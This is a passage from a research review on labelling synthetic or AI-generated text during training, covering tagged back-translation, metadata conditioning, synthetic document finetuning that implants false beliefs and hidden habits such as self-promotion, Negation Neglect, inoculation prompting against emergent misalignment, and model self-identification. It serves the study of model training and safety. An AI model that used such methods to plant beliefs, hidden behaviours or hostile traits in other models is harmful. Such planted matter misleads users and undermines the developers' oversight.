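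Earlier researchers had found that back-translation worked better if they dropped and shuffled some words in the synthetic half. They thought that this noise helped by making the sentences more diverse. Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019), in *Tagged Back-Translation*, suspected that it merely told the system which sentences were synthetic. If so, a single reserved token in front of each synthetic sentence should work as well. They compared the methods by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between a system's translation and a human one:

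| Training data | English to German | English to Romanian | English to French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 32.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| With untagged back-translations | 33.1 | 32.6 | 29.2 |
| With noised back-translations | 34.7 | 32.0 | 33.8 |
| With tagged back-translations | 34.8 | 33.0 | 34.1 |

Tagged back-translation outperformed untagged back-translation for all three language pairs. The gain was largest for French, where adding untagged synthetic sentences made the system worse than training on human pairs alone. The French result is also the least certain, because Caswell and colleagues ran each French experiment only once and suspected a flaw in their setup.

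Two further experiments support their explanation of the noise. In one, they added noise to the human pairs too, so that it no longer distinguished the sources. Tagging the synthetic sentences then raised the German average from 32.1 to 33.5. In the other, they trained only on synthetic pairs, so the model had no second source to distinguish, and adding noise lowered the score by about one point.

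Tags also helped for Romanian when Caswell and colleagues repeated the process, as experiments on model collapse do. They used the tagged system to help train a better reverse system, made new back-translations with it, and trained again. Scores rose by 0.7 points with tags and fell by 0.1 without them. For German, repeating the process with tags made no difference, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from such small effects.

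They then put the tag in front of ordinary human sentences at test time to see what the system had learned to associate with it. The average German score fell by 2.9 points, and the system left more English words untranslated. Words shared with the input made up 10.7% of its output with the tag and 8.9% without it, compared with 11.4% in the synthetic training pairs and 5.9% in the human ones. The tag had evidently come to trigger some features of machine-translated text. But the rate without the tag was well above the rate in the human pairs, which suggests that the system had also learned to produce some of those features without the tag.

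Marie, Rubino and Fujita (2020), in *Tagged Back-translation Revisited*, explained more precisely what the tag prevents. Standard test sets mix sentences that people wrote in the source language with sentences that people translated into it. Human and machine translations both tend to be simpler and more uniform than original text. Adding 25 million untagged back-translations to the training data raised scores on the translated sentences by up to 10.4 points and lowered scores on the original ones by up to 12.1. Scores on original sentences were always higher with tagged back-translations than with untagged ones. On the test with the 12.1-point loss, the tagged system scored 1.5 points above the system trained only on human translations.

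When the same team used the tag at test time, it lowered the score on original sentences by 2.0 to 11.1 points but raised the score on translated sentences in six of eight tests. *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* had reported the same pattern in 2019. The 2.9-point average loss that Caswell and colleagues found may therefore combine a larger loss on original sentences with a gain on translated ones.

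A tag only partly offset the harm from too much synthetic text. With up to 150 million back-translated sentences, tagging made the drop in scores smaller, but scores were still lower than those of systems trained with fewer back-translations.

The 12.1-point loss may exaggerate the harm a reader would notice. In *On the evaluation of machine translation systems trained with back translation*, professional translators judged that back-translation improved the translation of natural text as well as translated text, mainly by making the output more fluent. BLEU misses the improvement on natural text because the reference for a natural sentence is itself a translation. The tag clearly changes what these systems write, but it is less clear how much readers benefit.

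### Mixed results in later trials

The largest later comparison comes from *No Language Left Behind* (2022), Meta's project to translate among some 200 languages. Its training data included back-translations from two types of system and sentence pairs collected automatically from the web. The project compared no tags, one tag shared by all three sources, and a separate tag for each. On chrF++, a measure based mostly on matching sequences of characters, these scored 42.8, 44.0 and 44.2 for translation out of English, and 54.8, 55.5 and 55.9 for translation into English. The project's human judges could often detect a difference of 0.5. Most of the benefit came from having any tag, and separate tags added a little more. However, the shared tag did slightly better for translation from English into the languages with the least data.

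*The USYD-JD Speech Translation System for IWSLT 2021* (2021) reports a gain of 1.9 BLEU from tagged back-translation. It compares systems with and without the technique, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the tag rather than the additional sentences.

Tags have been less reliable with little data. Marie and colleagues found that a tag made almost no difference when they had only 200,000 human pairs. They suggest that the back-translations were so poor that the system did not confuse them with human translations. In *Tag-less Back-Translation* (Abdulmumin, Galadanci and Garba, 2019), which used at most about 150,000 human pairs, the tag lowered the score by 0.23 points for Vietnamese to English and raised it by 1.88 for German to English. Training on all the synthetic pairs before the human pairs scored higher than using the tag, by 1.78 and 1.08 points respectively.

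The order of the data can therefore serve some of the same purpose as a tag, but it matters which source comes last. When the same team trained the Vietnamese system on human pairs first and synthetic pairs last, it scored 18.9, compared with 22.2 for human pairs alone. A developer who kept synthetic text out of the final stage of training would not need to tag the documents, but would still need records of which ones were synthetic.

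All these experiments put the synthetic text on the input side. Other trials put it on the output side, so the system learned to produce machine-written sentences. In *Enhanced back-translation for low resource neural machine translation using self-training*, Abdulmumin, Galadanci and Isa (2020) tagged such pairs and found no significant difference, with BLEU scores of 21.02 with the tag and 20.98 without it. Caswell and colleagues had tried the same thing a year earlier and also saw no substantial difference, though the tagged version was often slightly worse.

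These failures make translation an imperfect guide to pretraining. A language model learns to produce the synthetic text in its corpus, as the systems in the unsuccessful trials did. But it also uses each token as context for predicting later ones, much as a translation system uses its input, and Yuan and colleagues' marks on unreliable tokens helped with those later predictions. These results suggest that a tag does more to help a model interpret synthetic text as context than to keep it from learning to generate similar text.

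The translation experiments also probably had more favorable conditions. One or two known systems produced all the back-translations, so the synthetic text had consistent patterns and every tag was correct. Neither would be true of web pages. A translation system also goes straight into use after this training, whereas a language model still goes through post-training, which could weaken or change a tag's meaning.

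### Source names in pretraining

Developers have labelled pretraining text for other purposes since at least 2019, when a model called CTRL learned from documents that began with a code for their source. In 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues applied conditional training to human preferences by putting a score in front of the pretraining text, according to *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025). The score came from a reward model, which estimates how much people would like a text. They could then put a high score in front of a prompt to get output that people would prefer. The method leaves undesirable text in the corpus and relies on the label to keep that text out of the output, as a provenance tag would.

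The strongest evidence that a label can improve learning, and not only control output, comes from an artificial experiment. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies and measured how many bits of biographical fact each parameter stored. Only an eighth of the training tokens came from useful biographies, whose facts each appeared 100 times. The rest came from junk biographies of 100 million other invented people, each of whom appeared so rarely that the model could learn almost nothing about them. The junk cut the model's capacity for useful facts to a twentieth of its level without junk. When every useful biography began with the same special token, the capacity fell only by half. When the useful facts appeared 300 times, the token removed the loss entirely, while models without it still stored only a third as much.

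Allen-Zhu and Li note that the result also holds if the junk carries the token instead, which is closer to a tag on synthetic text. They doubt that this would be practical, because junk comes from many websites and is hard to mark consistently. The experiment is a favorable case for a tag because useful and junk biographies used the same sentence templates, so a model had no other way to tell them apart. The junk was also worthless by design, unlike much synthetic text. Highly repetitive junk, which covered only 1,000 people, did no harm even without a token.

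Gao and colleagues tested labels in ordinary pretraining with a method called MeCo (metadata conditioning then cooldown). For the first 90% of training, each document begins with the name of the website it came from, such as en.wikipedia.org. The loss covers only the document, because also training on the label slightly hurt performance in early tests. For the last 10%, the documents have no labels.

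A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks. Standard pretraining reached 55.7% on the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to match the tagged model. The method also helped with two other web corpora and with models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, though Gao and colleagues had enough compute for only one run of each experiment. The model's perplexity on held-out text did not improve, so its higher benchmark scores did not come from better prediction overall.

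The last stage is necessary because a model can come to depend on its labels. A model trained with website names throughout averaged only 50.3% when Gao and colleagues tested it without them. On a set of difficult school science questions, it scored 28.8%, compared with 42.7% after standard pretraining. Spreading the unlabelled documents evenly through training prevented most of this loss, raising the average to 56.4%, only slightly below MeCo.

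The labels still affected the model's answers after the unlabelled stage. Gao and colleagues tested the finished model on common-sense questions without any worked examples. It answered 54.7% correctly with no label, 60.9% when the label named a trivia website, and 53.6% when it named 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. A developer could presumably stop using provenance tags late in training and still use them to steer the model afterwards. However, if the last stage contains unmarked synthetic documents, the model learns to mix human and synthetic styles whenever a tag is missing. Using only human text in the last stage would avoid this but would exclude useful synthetic documents. MeCo's last stage used the same kind of web text as the first, so its results do not show which choice is better.

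The labels did not have to mean anything. When Gao and colleagues replaced each website's name with a random string, the average was still 56.7%. Short topic descriptions written by a model worked almost as well, at 56.6%, but labels containing only the last part of the name, such as "org", gave 56.2%. Labels seem to help by marking which documents belong together, in fairly small groups.

### Would a two-valued tag be too coarse?

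An AI-or-human tag divides a corpus into only two groups. Two studies from 2025 give reason to doubt that such a coarse label would speed up training. Both trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text and left 10% of the text, spread throughout training, unlabelled.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared full web addresses, quality scores, and topic and format categories as labels. A model trained with web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match standard training on 100 billion. The other labels brought no clear benefit, and adding a quality score to the web address removed the gain. The gain from web addresses also depended on the test. When each question came with five worked examples, the average score rose from 46.7% to 47.8%, but without examples it rose only from 46.7% to 46.9%. Rei Higuchi and colleagues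 had found in experiments on artificial data that labels help only when a prompt is long enough to show what kind of text it is, and can hurt when it is short. Fan and colleagues also failed to reproduce MeCo's gain, perhaps because they used different data, models and evaluation software.

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) then tried more detailed versions of the same labels in *Beyond URLs*. They also put labels after the document and kept them in the loss, so the model had to predict them. Without labels, the average over nine benchmarks was 46.7%.

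| Label | Possible values | Label before the text | Label after the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full web address | a different one for each page | 47.7% | 46.8% |
| Rounded quality score | 3 | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Detailed quality score | about 25 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| Fixed topic and format categories | 576 | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Free descriptions of topic and format | unlimited | 47.3% | 47.3% |

The detailed quality score, when placed before the text, also matched the 100-billion-token result after 60 billion tokens, while the coarse labels made no noticeable difference. Fan and colleagues conclude that labels need fine detail to speed up training. The number of possible values can't be the whole explanation, because a score with about 25 possible values helped and a set of 576 categories did not. The differences are also small. Adding the same five new tokens to every document raised the average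 to 47.1%, even though those tokens gave no information about the text. Some of the gains may therefore have little to do with what a label records.

A two-valued provenance tag would be coarser than every label in the table, which suggests that putting it before the text would not make pretraining noticeably faster. A tag that names the model, its version and the prompt would be closer to the labels that helped, although Caswell and colleagues found that replacing their single tag with a different one for each year of news text made no difference.

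Two-valued tags helped in back-translation and in the experiment with invented biographies, so a coarse tag can still be useful. In both cases the tag marked a difference that mattered for the task and that the systems had not fully used on their own. The biographies were the extreme case, because nothing in their wording showed which ones were junk. By contrast, a model can probably infer most of a rounded quality score from a page's first few sentences, so the label adds little. By the same reasoning, a provenance tag would add most where synthetic text is hard to recognize, but a detector is also most likely to tag those documents wrongly.

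Speed is also only one possible benefit. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, the topic and format categories did not accelerate training, but they still steered the model's output. Giving the finished model categories that matched the task raised its average score from 46.7% to 47.5%. Fan and colleagues could also strengthen a label's effect while the model was writing. Before converting the model's raw scores for possible next tokens into probabilities, they computed

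score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label).

Setting γ to 1 gives the label's ordinary effect, and larger values exaggerate it. The experiments mostly used 1.5. A developer could apply the same formula to a human tag to push the output further from patterns typical of synthetic text, but the results would no longer follow the probabilities the model had learned.

The label's position may also matter. Placing the rounded quality score before the text had no effect, but placing it after the text let the model match the 100-billion-token result with 20% less training. To predict the label, the model had to estimate the document's quality itself. None of these studies tried a provenance label in either position, and the closest evidence on recognizing authorship concerns human writers. *Beyond URLs* tested how well a simple classifier could use a model's internal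 activity to identify which of 13 newspaper writers had written an article. The classifier did best on models trained with web addresses or free-form descriptions of topic and format, and worst on the model trained without labels.

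## Do models learn less from text labelled false or artificial?

People can remember a story without believing it if they are told it is invented. If language models learned the same way, labelling doubtful text would let them pick up its vocabulary and style without its errors. Experiments with such labels have had mixed results, and much of the variation seems to come from how much a label helps the model predict the text that follows.

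### Learning which sources to trust

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) used labels that had no meaning before training. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions and answers about famous people, with most of the names replaced by random aliases. Other training examples, which they call definitions, stated who an alias stood for. Each definition began with one of two labels, both random six-character strings.

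In the first stage of training, one string introduced reliable definitions. It might precede "xyz Cleopatra", and the answers to questions about xyz would then fit Cleopatra, such as "queen" for xyz's occupation. The other string introduced unreliable definitions. It might precede "abc Socrates", but the answers about abc never fit Socrates and might, for example, place abc in the United Kingdom. No text explained the strings, so the model could learn what they meant only by connecting definitions with questions that appeared in separate training examples.

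The second stage contained new definitions and no questions. The reliable string might introduce "bgn Darwin" and the unreliable one "qwe Curie". When Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked about the new aliases, the model answered as if bgn were Darwin more often than it answered as if qwe were Curie. It might say, for example, that qwe was a king rather than a scientist, which showed that it had not fully absorbed the second definition. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the two strings differently, so the difference must have come from the first stage. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later examples.

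The effect was small but appeared consistently across 20 runs with different random strings. It first became noticeable in models with one billion parameters and grew with model size. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected this, since a model must have learned that Socrates did not live in the United Kingdom before it can detect that a definition is wrong. The effect also depended on how reliably the strings distinguished good definitions from bad ones. When each string introduced as many good definitions as bad ones, the strings had no effect on the model. When they were right 95% of the time, they influenced the model more than whether a particular definition agreed with the answers.

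However, when the test asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a third string, which it had never seen before, than on those with the reliable string. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, and it did not happen when they merged the two stages. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can learn to discount an unreliable source than that it gives extra weight to a reliable one. It also suggests that an unfamiliar label does not by itself make a model learn less.

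A possible mechanism involves gradients, the directions in which training adjusts a model's parameters. Let g_d be the gradient of the loss on a definition and g_q the gradient of the loss on a related question. A small training step on the definition, of size η, changes the loss on the question by approximately

− η g_d · g_q.

A training step on a definition helps the model answer the related question only if the gradients for the two point in similar directions. After the first stage, these gradients were more closely aligned for definitions with the reliable string. The loss on the definitions was almost the same for both strings, so the model learned to reproduce both kinds of sentence equally well, but what it learned carried over to questions more when the definition had the reliable string. The reason the gradients became aligned is less clear. Larger training batches weakened the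 effect, as one theory predicts, but they also made the model worse at everything else.

These definitions were a few words long, and the training set contained thousands of questions whose answers showed which definitions were wrong. Web pages seldom come with answers that their claims can be checked against.

### Implanting a belief with synthetic documents

Synthetic document finetuning tests what models learn from whole documents. Researchers choose a claim, have a language model write thousands of documents that assume it is true, and train another model on them. They do this to study how a model would act if it held the belief. Tice and colleagues used a similar process to produce their stories about good and bad AIs.

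Slocum, Minder and colleagues, in *Believe It or Not* (2025), describe a common method. They begin with a detailed description of a world where the claim is true, such as one where bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model lists kinds of documents that might mention this, such as textbooks and news articles, then writes and revises the documents. The final training set has 40,000 of them, averaging about 500 tokens, plus an equal number of ordinary web pages. Slocum and colleagues mostly fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been trained as an assistant, on one claim at a time.

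In this research, a model "believes" a claim if it answers and acts as though the claim were true. The cake model used 450°F when it wrote software for a smart oven, and the temperature could influence its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Most implanted beliefs survived a debate with another model that argued against them. Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were more fragile.

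As a side effect, the method makes models bring up the implanted claim where it does not belong. After training on a false account of how the drug Relyvrio won approval, a model mentioned Relyvrio when asked how regulators assess drugs for rare diseases in general. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by putting the same short prefix, DOCTAG, in front of every synthetic document and masking the loss on the prefix. The model then learned to expect the subject after the prefix and mentioned it less often elsewhere. It also became almost unable to name the implanted claim when told it had recently been trained on something false.

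The DOCTAG prefix had little effect on belief. Users never typed it during the tests, but the model still gave the false answer when a question concerned the claim. The prefix limited when the model mentioned the claim, not whether it accepted it. This partly answers the worry that facts from tagged documents might become available only after the tag, at least for direct questions.

The safety lab Apollo Research stopped using the DOCTAG prefix in 2026 because it wanted its models to draw on implanted facts without being asked about them. The models could recall an implanted fact when asked directly, but often didn't use it in their reasoning or actions during longer tasks. The knowledge seemed to come up more readily without the prefix. Apollo also left the ordinary web pages out of some experiments for the same reason. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026)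 also describes training on synthetic documents without the prefix.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, measured another side effect, which they call reality drift. They used synthetic documents to give Qwen3-14B hidden habits, such as promoting itself or favoring animal welfare. The documents mentioned invented companies and people, and the trained models became more likely to treat other invented things as real. The researchers measured this by comparing the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word after a question about whether something exists. The model gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real before training and a 53% chance afterwards.

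DOCTAG removed much of this drift. The average probability the model gave to well-known fictional things fell from 51.7% to 25.7%, and for newly made-up ones from 58.8% to 27.7%. But the habits the documents were meant to teach also weakened, by 12.8 points on a 100-point scale. The prefix doesn't indicate whether a document is true or who wrote it, yet it changed how far the documents' effects spread. Of the labels in this section, it is the most similar to a masked provenance tag, although all the documents it was attached to covered the same narrow subject.

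### Warnings that a document is false

Slocum and colleagues tested a warning similar to a provenance tag. They began every training document with a statement that it was "a synthetic document inserted into LLM training data" to make models believe something false. The warning weakened models' belief in the most implausible claims, such as a false law of gravity, but had little or no effect on plausible ones. A longer warning that identified the false parts worked no better, and neither did a line attributing the document to "Makebelievistan".

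When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the model identified the disclaimer and classified the documents as false. Even without a disclaimer, the original Llama model rated the documents as highly synthetic for most subjects, but training on them still changed its beliefs. Replacing the fictional experts and institutions in the documents with famous ones, or removing them altogether, made no clear difference to belief. A source's record did matter in implicit meta-learning, but Slocum and colleagues changed only how credible the sources looked and did not first train the model to rely on some of them more than others.

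Harry Mayne and colleagues followed this up in 2026 with more forceful warnings and named the result Negation Neglect. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-meter gold medal at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they generated documents that treated it as true, then opened and closed each document with several sentences saying that it was fabricated and that nobody should believe it. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, on the documents for each claim. They measured belief with 50 questions per claim, including some that challenged the model's first answer.

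| What the model received | Average belief in the claims |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, without training | 15.3% |

The warnings lowered belief by less than four percentage points. The model understood the warnings, since it mostly rejected the claims when it read the documents in its prompt instead of training on them (last row). Belief remained about as high when every sentence that mentioned a claim had a reminder before and after it that the claim was false. The effect appeared in all the models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5.

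Belief fell to 39.9% when the warnings also gave the true version of events, for instance that Noah Lyles won the race, though it remained highest for the more plausible claims. Putting the negation inside the sentence reduced belief most. For two claims, the team generated documents that naturally described the claim as a myth, with sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold." Belief was 0% for one claim and 7% for the other.

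The 7% came from a claim that an invented man, Brennan Holloway, was a dentist. The trained model denied this in open conversation but still tended to write "dentist" when filling in a missing word, because so many documents had paired his name with the profession. When the team stopped training the model to predict words related to dentistry, the figure fell to 1.6%.

Labels other than "false" also failed to stop models from believing the claims. Mayne and colleagues tried four, including a statement that the claim was fiction and a statement that it had a 3% chance of being true. In a smaller Qwen model, average belief in the claims rose from 12% to more than 97% with every label.

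They also tested labels on bad behavior. They generated chat transcripts in which an assistant misbehaved and put a warning at the top that models should not respond like this. Training on these transcripts made Qwen3-30B-A3B misbehave about as often as training on the same transcripts without warnings did. The effect was strongest on questions similar to the training material and did not appear in every model.

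Retracted scientific papers may be an example outside the laboratory. Journals usually mark them with a short notice and leave the text unchanged. In rough early checks, the team found that some models repeated a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about the subject, even though they could say that the paper was retracted when asked about it directly. This is weak evidence, because the models' training data probably also included copies from before the retraction.

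### Context that does change what a model learns

In other experiments, a single line of context sharply changed what a model learned. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to math problems written entirely in Spanish and capital letters. A model trained on these answers normally picks up both habits. When every training example began with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to capitalize but almost never used Spanish once the prompt was removed. A prompt about capital letters had the reverse effect.

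The same method limited emergent misalignment, a more serious problem in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code can become hostile on unrelated subjects. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the training examples and tested the model without that line. The broad hostility almost disappeared, but the model still wrote insecure code. A control prompt with similar wording that did not mention any flaw in the code did not have this effect.

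They suggest that a fitting prompt makes the training text less surprising, so the model changes less in training. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the training loss pushes that token's score upward with a strength of 1 − p. If a Spanish word has a probability of 1% after a neutral prompt and 90% after an instruction to speak Spanish, the push is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.10 with it. The model can already follow the instruction, so training does little to make it speak Spanish in general.

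A warning that a document is false gives the model almost no information about which false claim comes next. So to predict thousands of documents about Ed Sheeran's gold medal, the model still has to store the connection between Sheeran and the medal.

An unpublished test by Mayne and colleagues supports this explanation. They put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message, masked the loss on that paragraph, and trained the model to produce a whole document in reply. The model did not come to believe the claim at all. The paragraph had already supplied the information the document would otherwise have taught.

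One test by Slocum and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained a model on chats whose system prompt stated false claims, said they were false, and told the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed the prompt, the model did not believe the claims. They think pretending kept the training from changing what the model says in its ordinary, truthful role. But the prompt also stated the claims in advance, so pretending may not be the whole explanation. However, a summary of the false claims at the top of ordinary documents did not prevent belief. If the loss covers such a summary, the model has to learn the claims to predict it. Masking the summary from the loss removes that need.

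Predictability explains why the model must store something, but not why it stores the claim as true. The model could instead learn that Sheeran's victory is a well-known false story, which would predict the documents equally well. Mayne and colleagues showed that this is possible by training a model on documents with warnings, together with 150 questions whose answers never affirmed the claim. The model learned to deny the claim, and its loss on new documents with warnings was 1.12, the same as for a model trained without the questions. When they removed the questions and continued training on the documents, belief in the claim quickly returned.

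Inoculation works better the more strongly the prompt brings out the unwanted trait before training, according to a concurrent paper by Nevan Wichers and colleagues, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) adds that some traits are hard to bring out with any prompt, which limits the method. Tan and colleagues also found that the instruction "You write secure code" could still trigger hostile answers from a model they had inoculated.

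### Learned labels and varied data

A label with no initial meaning can inoculate a model against a trait after training links the two. Tan and colleagues first trained a small Qwen model to answer in capital letters when its prompt said "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it said "You are Bob". They then used each line as the prompt while training the model on answers in capitalized Spanish. "You are Bob" limited how much the model learned to answer in Spanish about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish did. "You are Alice" also limited how much it learned to answer in capitals, but less effectively. Neither name would have helped without the earlier training.

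Mayne's models could already interpret the word "false" in a prompt, as their answers about documents there showed, but nothing had trained them to learn less from text that followed it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model did acquire something like that ability, in training where the labels were useful. Its reliable and unreliable sources appeared side by side, and questions about many different people showed which source was reliable. In Mayne's experiment, every document for a given claim repeated the claim and carried a warning. The warning never separated good information from bad, so training did not reward the model for using it.

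Thousands of varied examples can teach a model to use a label on new facts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) generated about ten thousand false facts and several hundred documents for each. They put the relevant fact in a masked tag at the top of every document and trained Qwen3-8B on these documents. They also included some true facts so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They wanted the model to accept any fact placed in the tag, even one it had never trained on.

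On simple questions about new facts, the original model acted on the tagged fact without citing the tag as its source in 9% of answers. The rate was 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. All the facts came from the same generator, which probably made the task easier. The model also often gave up the belief when a user challenged it.

The training taught the model to rely on the tag, the opposite of skepticism, but it shows that a label's effect can extend to new content if the training data vary enough. The model also kept most of its ability to distinguish real things from invented ones, which models trained on a single false claim tended to lose. Each fact appeared in the tag before it appeared in the document, so the model had less need to store thousands of falsehoods as general knowledge.

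It is uncertain whether varied data would also teach a model to heed warnings. Mayne and colleagues tried this on a small scale, combining documents that carried warnings about many claims with documents that coherently described those claims as false. Their results were mixed or negative, but they think a larger attempt, perhaps during pretraining, could succeed.

Pretraining gives some reason for optimism, because models train on a great deal of fiction without coming to treat it as true. The unmodified Qwen3-14B that Nutter and colleagues tested gave Harry Potter only a 1% chance of being real. Labels on novels are unlikely to be the main reason, because many other documents discuss Harry Potter as a character in books and films. Those documents state the correct view directly, as the successful negations in Mayne's experiments did. An obscure false claim on an automated web page may have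 no other document to correct it.

The harm from synthetic documents also depends on when in training the model sees them. Nutter and colleagues compared training on them before and after post-training. Both versions learned to treat the invented companies and people in the documents as real. They also became more likely to believe that unrelated made-up things were real. The probability they assigned was only five points higher than a control model's after midtraining, but it rose by roughly 30 points when the finished assistant was trained. Some side effects seen in fine-tuning experiments may therefore be much smaller when the model sees the same text earlier. The comparison did not include warnings, so it can't show whether Negation Neglect would also shrink.

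### What an "AI-generated" tag would change

None of these experiments attached a plain "AI-generated" tag to ordinary documents and measured belief in their contents, so we have to infer its effect. The tag alone would probably not reduce a model's belief much. Llama learned plausible falsehoods from documents labelled both synthetic and false, and a tag that mentions only authorship gives less reason for doubt.

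That is partly an advantage, because developers want models to learn the facts in good synthetic text. The experiments with DOCTAG suggest that a model would still be able to use those facts without the tag, but might use them less readily in tasks that don't ask for them directly.

The tag could do more to limit the spread of style and habits than of specific claims, because it makes typical AI phrases easier to predict, much as "You are Bob" did for Spanish. Unlike Mayne's masked paragraph, a two-valued tag can't supply a document's specific claims in advance. A more detailed tag that included the prompt behind a document could supply some of them, but it would weaken the learning of useful facts as well as false claims.

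Over a whole pretraining run, the tag could also acquire an unintended meaning. If tagged documents often contradicted the rest of the corpus, the model might learn to discount them, as it did with the unreliable string. If most of them were accurate rewrites, it might learn to rely on tagged text, including false claims on automated product pages. If one tag covered both kinds of document, it would be a poor indicator of accuracy, and implicit meta-learning would be weak. Separate tags for checked rewrites and unchecked web pages would give the model a more consistent pattern to learn.

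## Could tags help a model tell itself apart from other AIs?

A simple AI-or-human tag could make a model more likely to name the wrong maker. An example with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose a pretraining corpus contains 1,000 passages in which a speaker answers the question "Who made you?" People wrote 200 of them, mostly as jokes and fiction. A famous assistant called Aster wrote 640, all of which name its maker, Aster Labs. Several smaller assistants wrote the other 160 and name their own makers. A new company pretrains a model called Nova on this corpus, then adds 200 post-training conversations in which Nova correctly names that company. If Nova answered by counting the passages with a matching tag, it would give these answers:

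| Stage | Tag before the answer | Names Aster Labs | Names Nova's maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | none | 64% | 0% |
| After pretraining | AI | 80% | 0% |
| After post-training | AI | 64% | 20% |
| After post-training | Nova | 0% | 100% |

The AI tag raises the wrong answer's share from 64% to 80% because it excludes the human passages, so Aster's text makes up more of what remains. The tag is accurate, since Nova is an AI, but it groups Nova with Aster. If each tag names the model that produced the text, Aster's answers are tagged separately from Nova's 200 conversations and don't outweigh them.

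In real models, post-training comes last and has more influence per example, so most finished assistants usually give the right name. The AI tag would also do less harm in an ordinary chat, where the layout already shows that an assistant is speaking. If Nova assigned 98% probability to that from the layout alone, the tag would raise the probability of the wrong answer only from about 78% to 80%. A two-valued tag would therefore probably make identity confusion in a chat only slightly worse.

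### Text without names can carry an identity

*Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* shows a similar effect in a real model. The researchers asked the base model OLMo-3-32B 22 questions about its identity, eight times each. It identified as GPT in 25.6% of its answers, as Claude and DeepSeek in 4.0% each, and as Gemini in 2.3%. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 everyday questions with answers written by people, after removing anything that mentioned AI models or companies. The GPT share rose to 45.5%. Part of the increase came from the model naming some AI more often, but GPT's share of those names also rose, from 51.1% to 72.7%. The training had taught the model to answer as an assistant without indicating which one, and it chose the most famous assistant more often.

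When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the answers instead, again with all names removed, the model identified itself as Claude 52.8% of the time, compared with 2.8% after training on the human answers. Claude's style seems to have been the main cause. Rewriting the answers in crude "caveman" English removed nearly all of the effect in two of the three models tested this way. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, 28 percentage points of the original 66-point effect remained. The researchers think the models had already learned during pretraining to recognize Claude's writing and associate it with Claude's name. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect on OLMo's identity. The experiment used one training run per condition, so small differences are unreliable, but a 50-point rise is hard to attribute to chance.

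A tag naming the generating model could compete with style as a sign of identity. If such tags were always correct, an ideal predictor would have no reason to consider style when deciding who wrote a passage. Once some tags are wrong, style matters again. Suppose that 5% of the passages tagged "Nova" really come from Aster, and that a certain style is 20 times as common in Aster's writing as in Nova's. For a passage with Nova's tag and that style, the odds that Aster wrote it are

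0.05/0.95 × 20 ≈ 1.05,

so the tag and the style almost cancel out. If only 0.1% of the tags are wrong, the probability that Aster wrote the passage falls to about 2%.

It is much harder to tag text accurately with the name of the model that wrote it than to tag it as AI or human. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, identified the model behind passages about financial risk with 98.7% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 53.1% after paraphrasing and 29.0% after rewriting in another style, while accuracy in separating generated from human text remained almost perfect. This difficulty matters mainly for text from the web, because developers have no records of its source.

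Better self-recognition might do more than help a model name itself correctly. According to *Self-Recognition Finetuning can Reverse and Prevent Emergent Misalignment*, several models' accuracy at picking their own text out of a pair fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, after the kind of fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment. Training the models to recognize their own text reduced or prevented the misalignment, and training that confused their identity made it worse. These experiments used fine-tuning, so they don't show that a pretraining tag would have the same effect.

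### Which tag should the model's own words carry?

A new model has written nothing before its own pretraining, so no document in its pretraining corpus could accurately be tagged with its name. A developer could run the finished model without a tag, give it a tag used in training for other authors' text, or create a new tag and supply text to go with it.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues (2023) treat a language model as a predictor of documents. They consider it dangerous to ask the model to predict other AIs, which may be unsafe, and would rather have it predict human authors. They expect the danger to grow as AI improves. An exceptionally strong chess game probably came from human champions in 1990 but almost certainly from a computer by 2022. Similarly, a model asked for exceptionally good research might predict what an AI would write.

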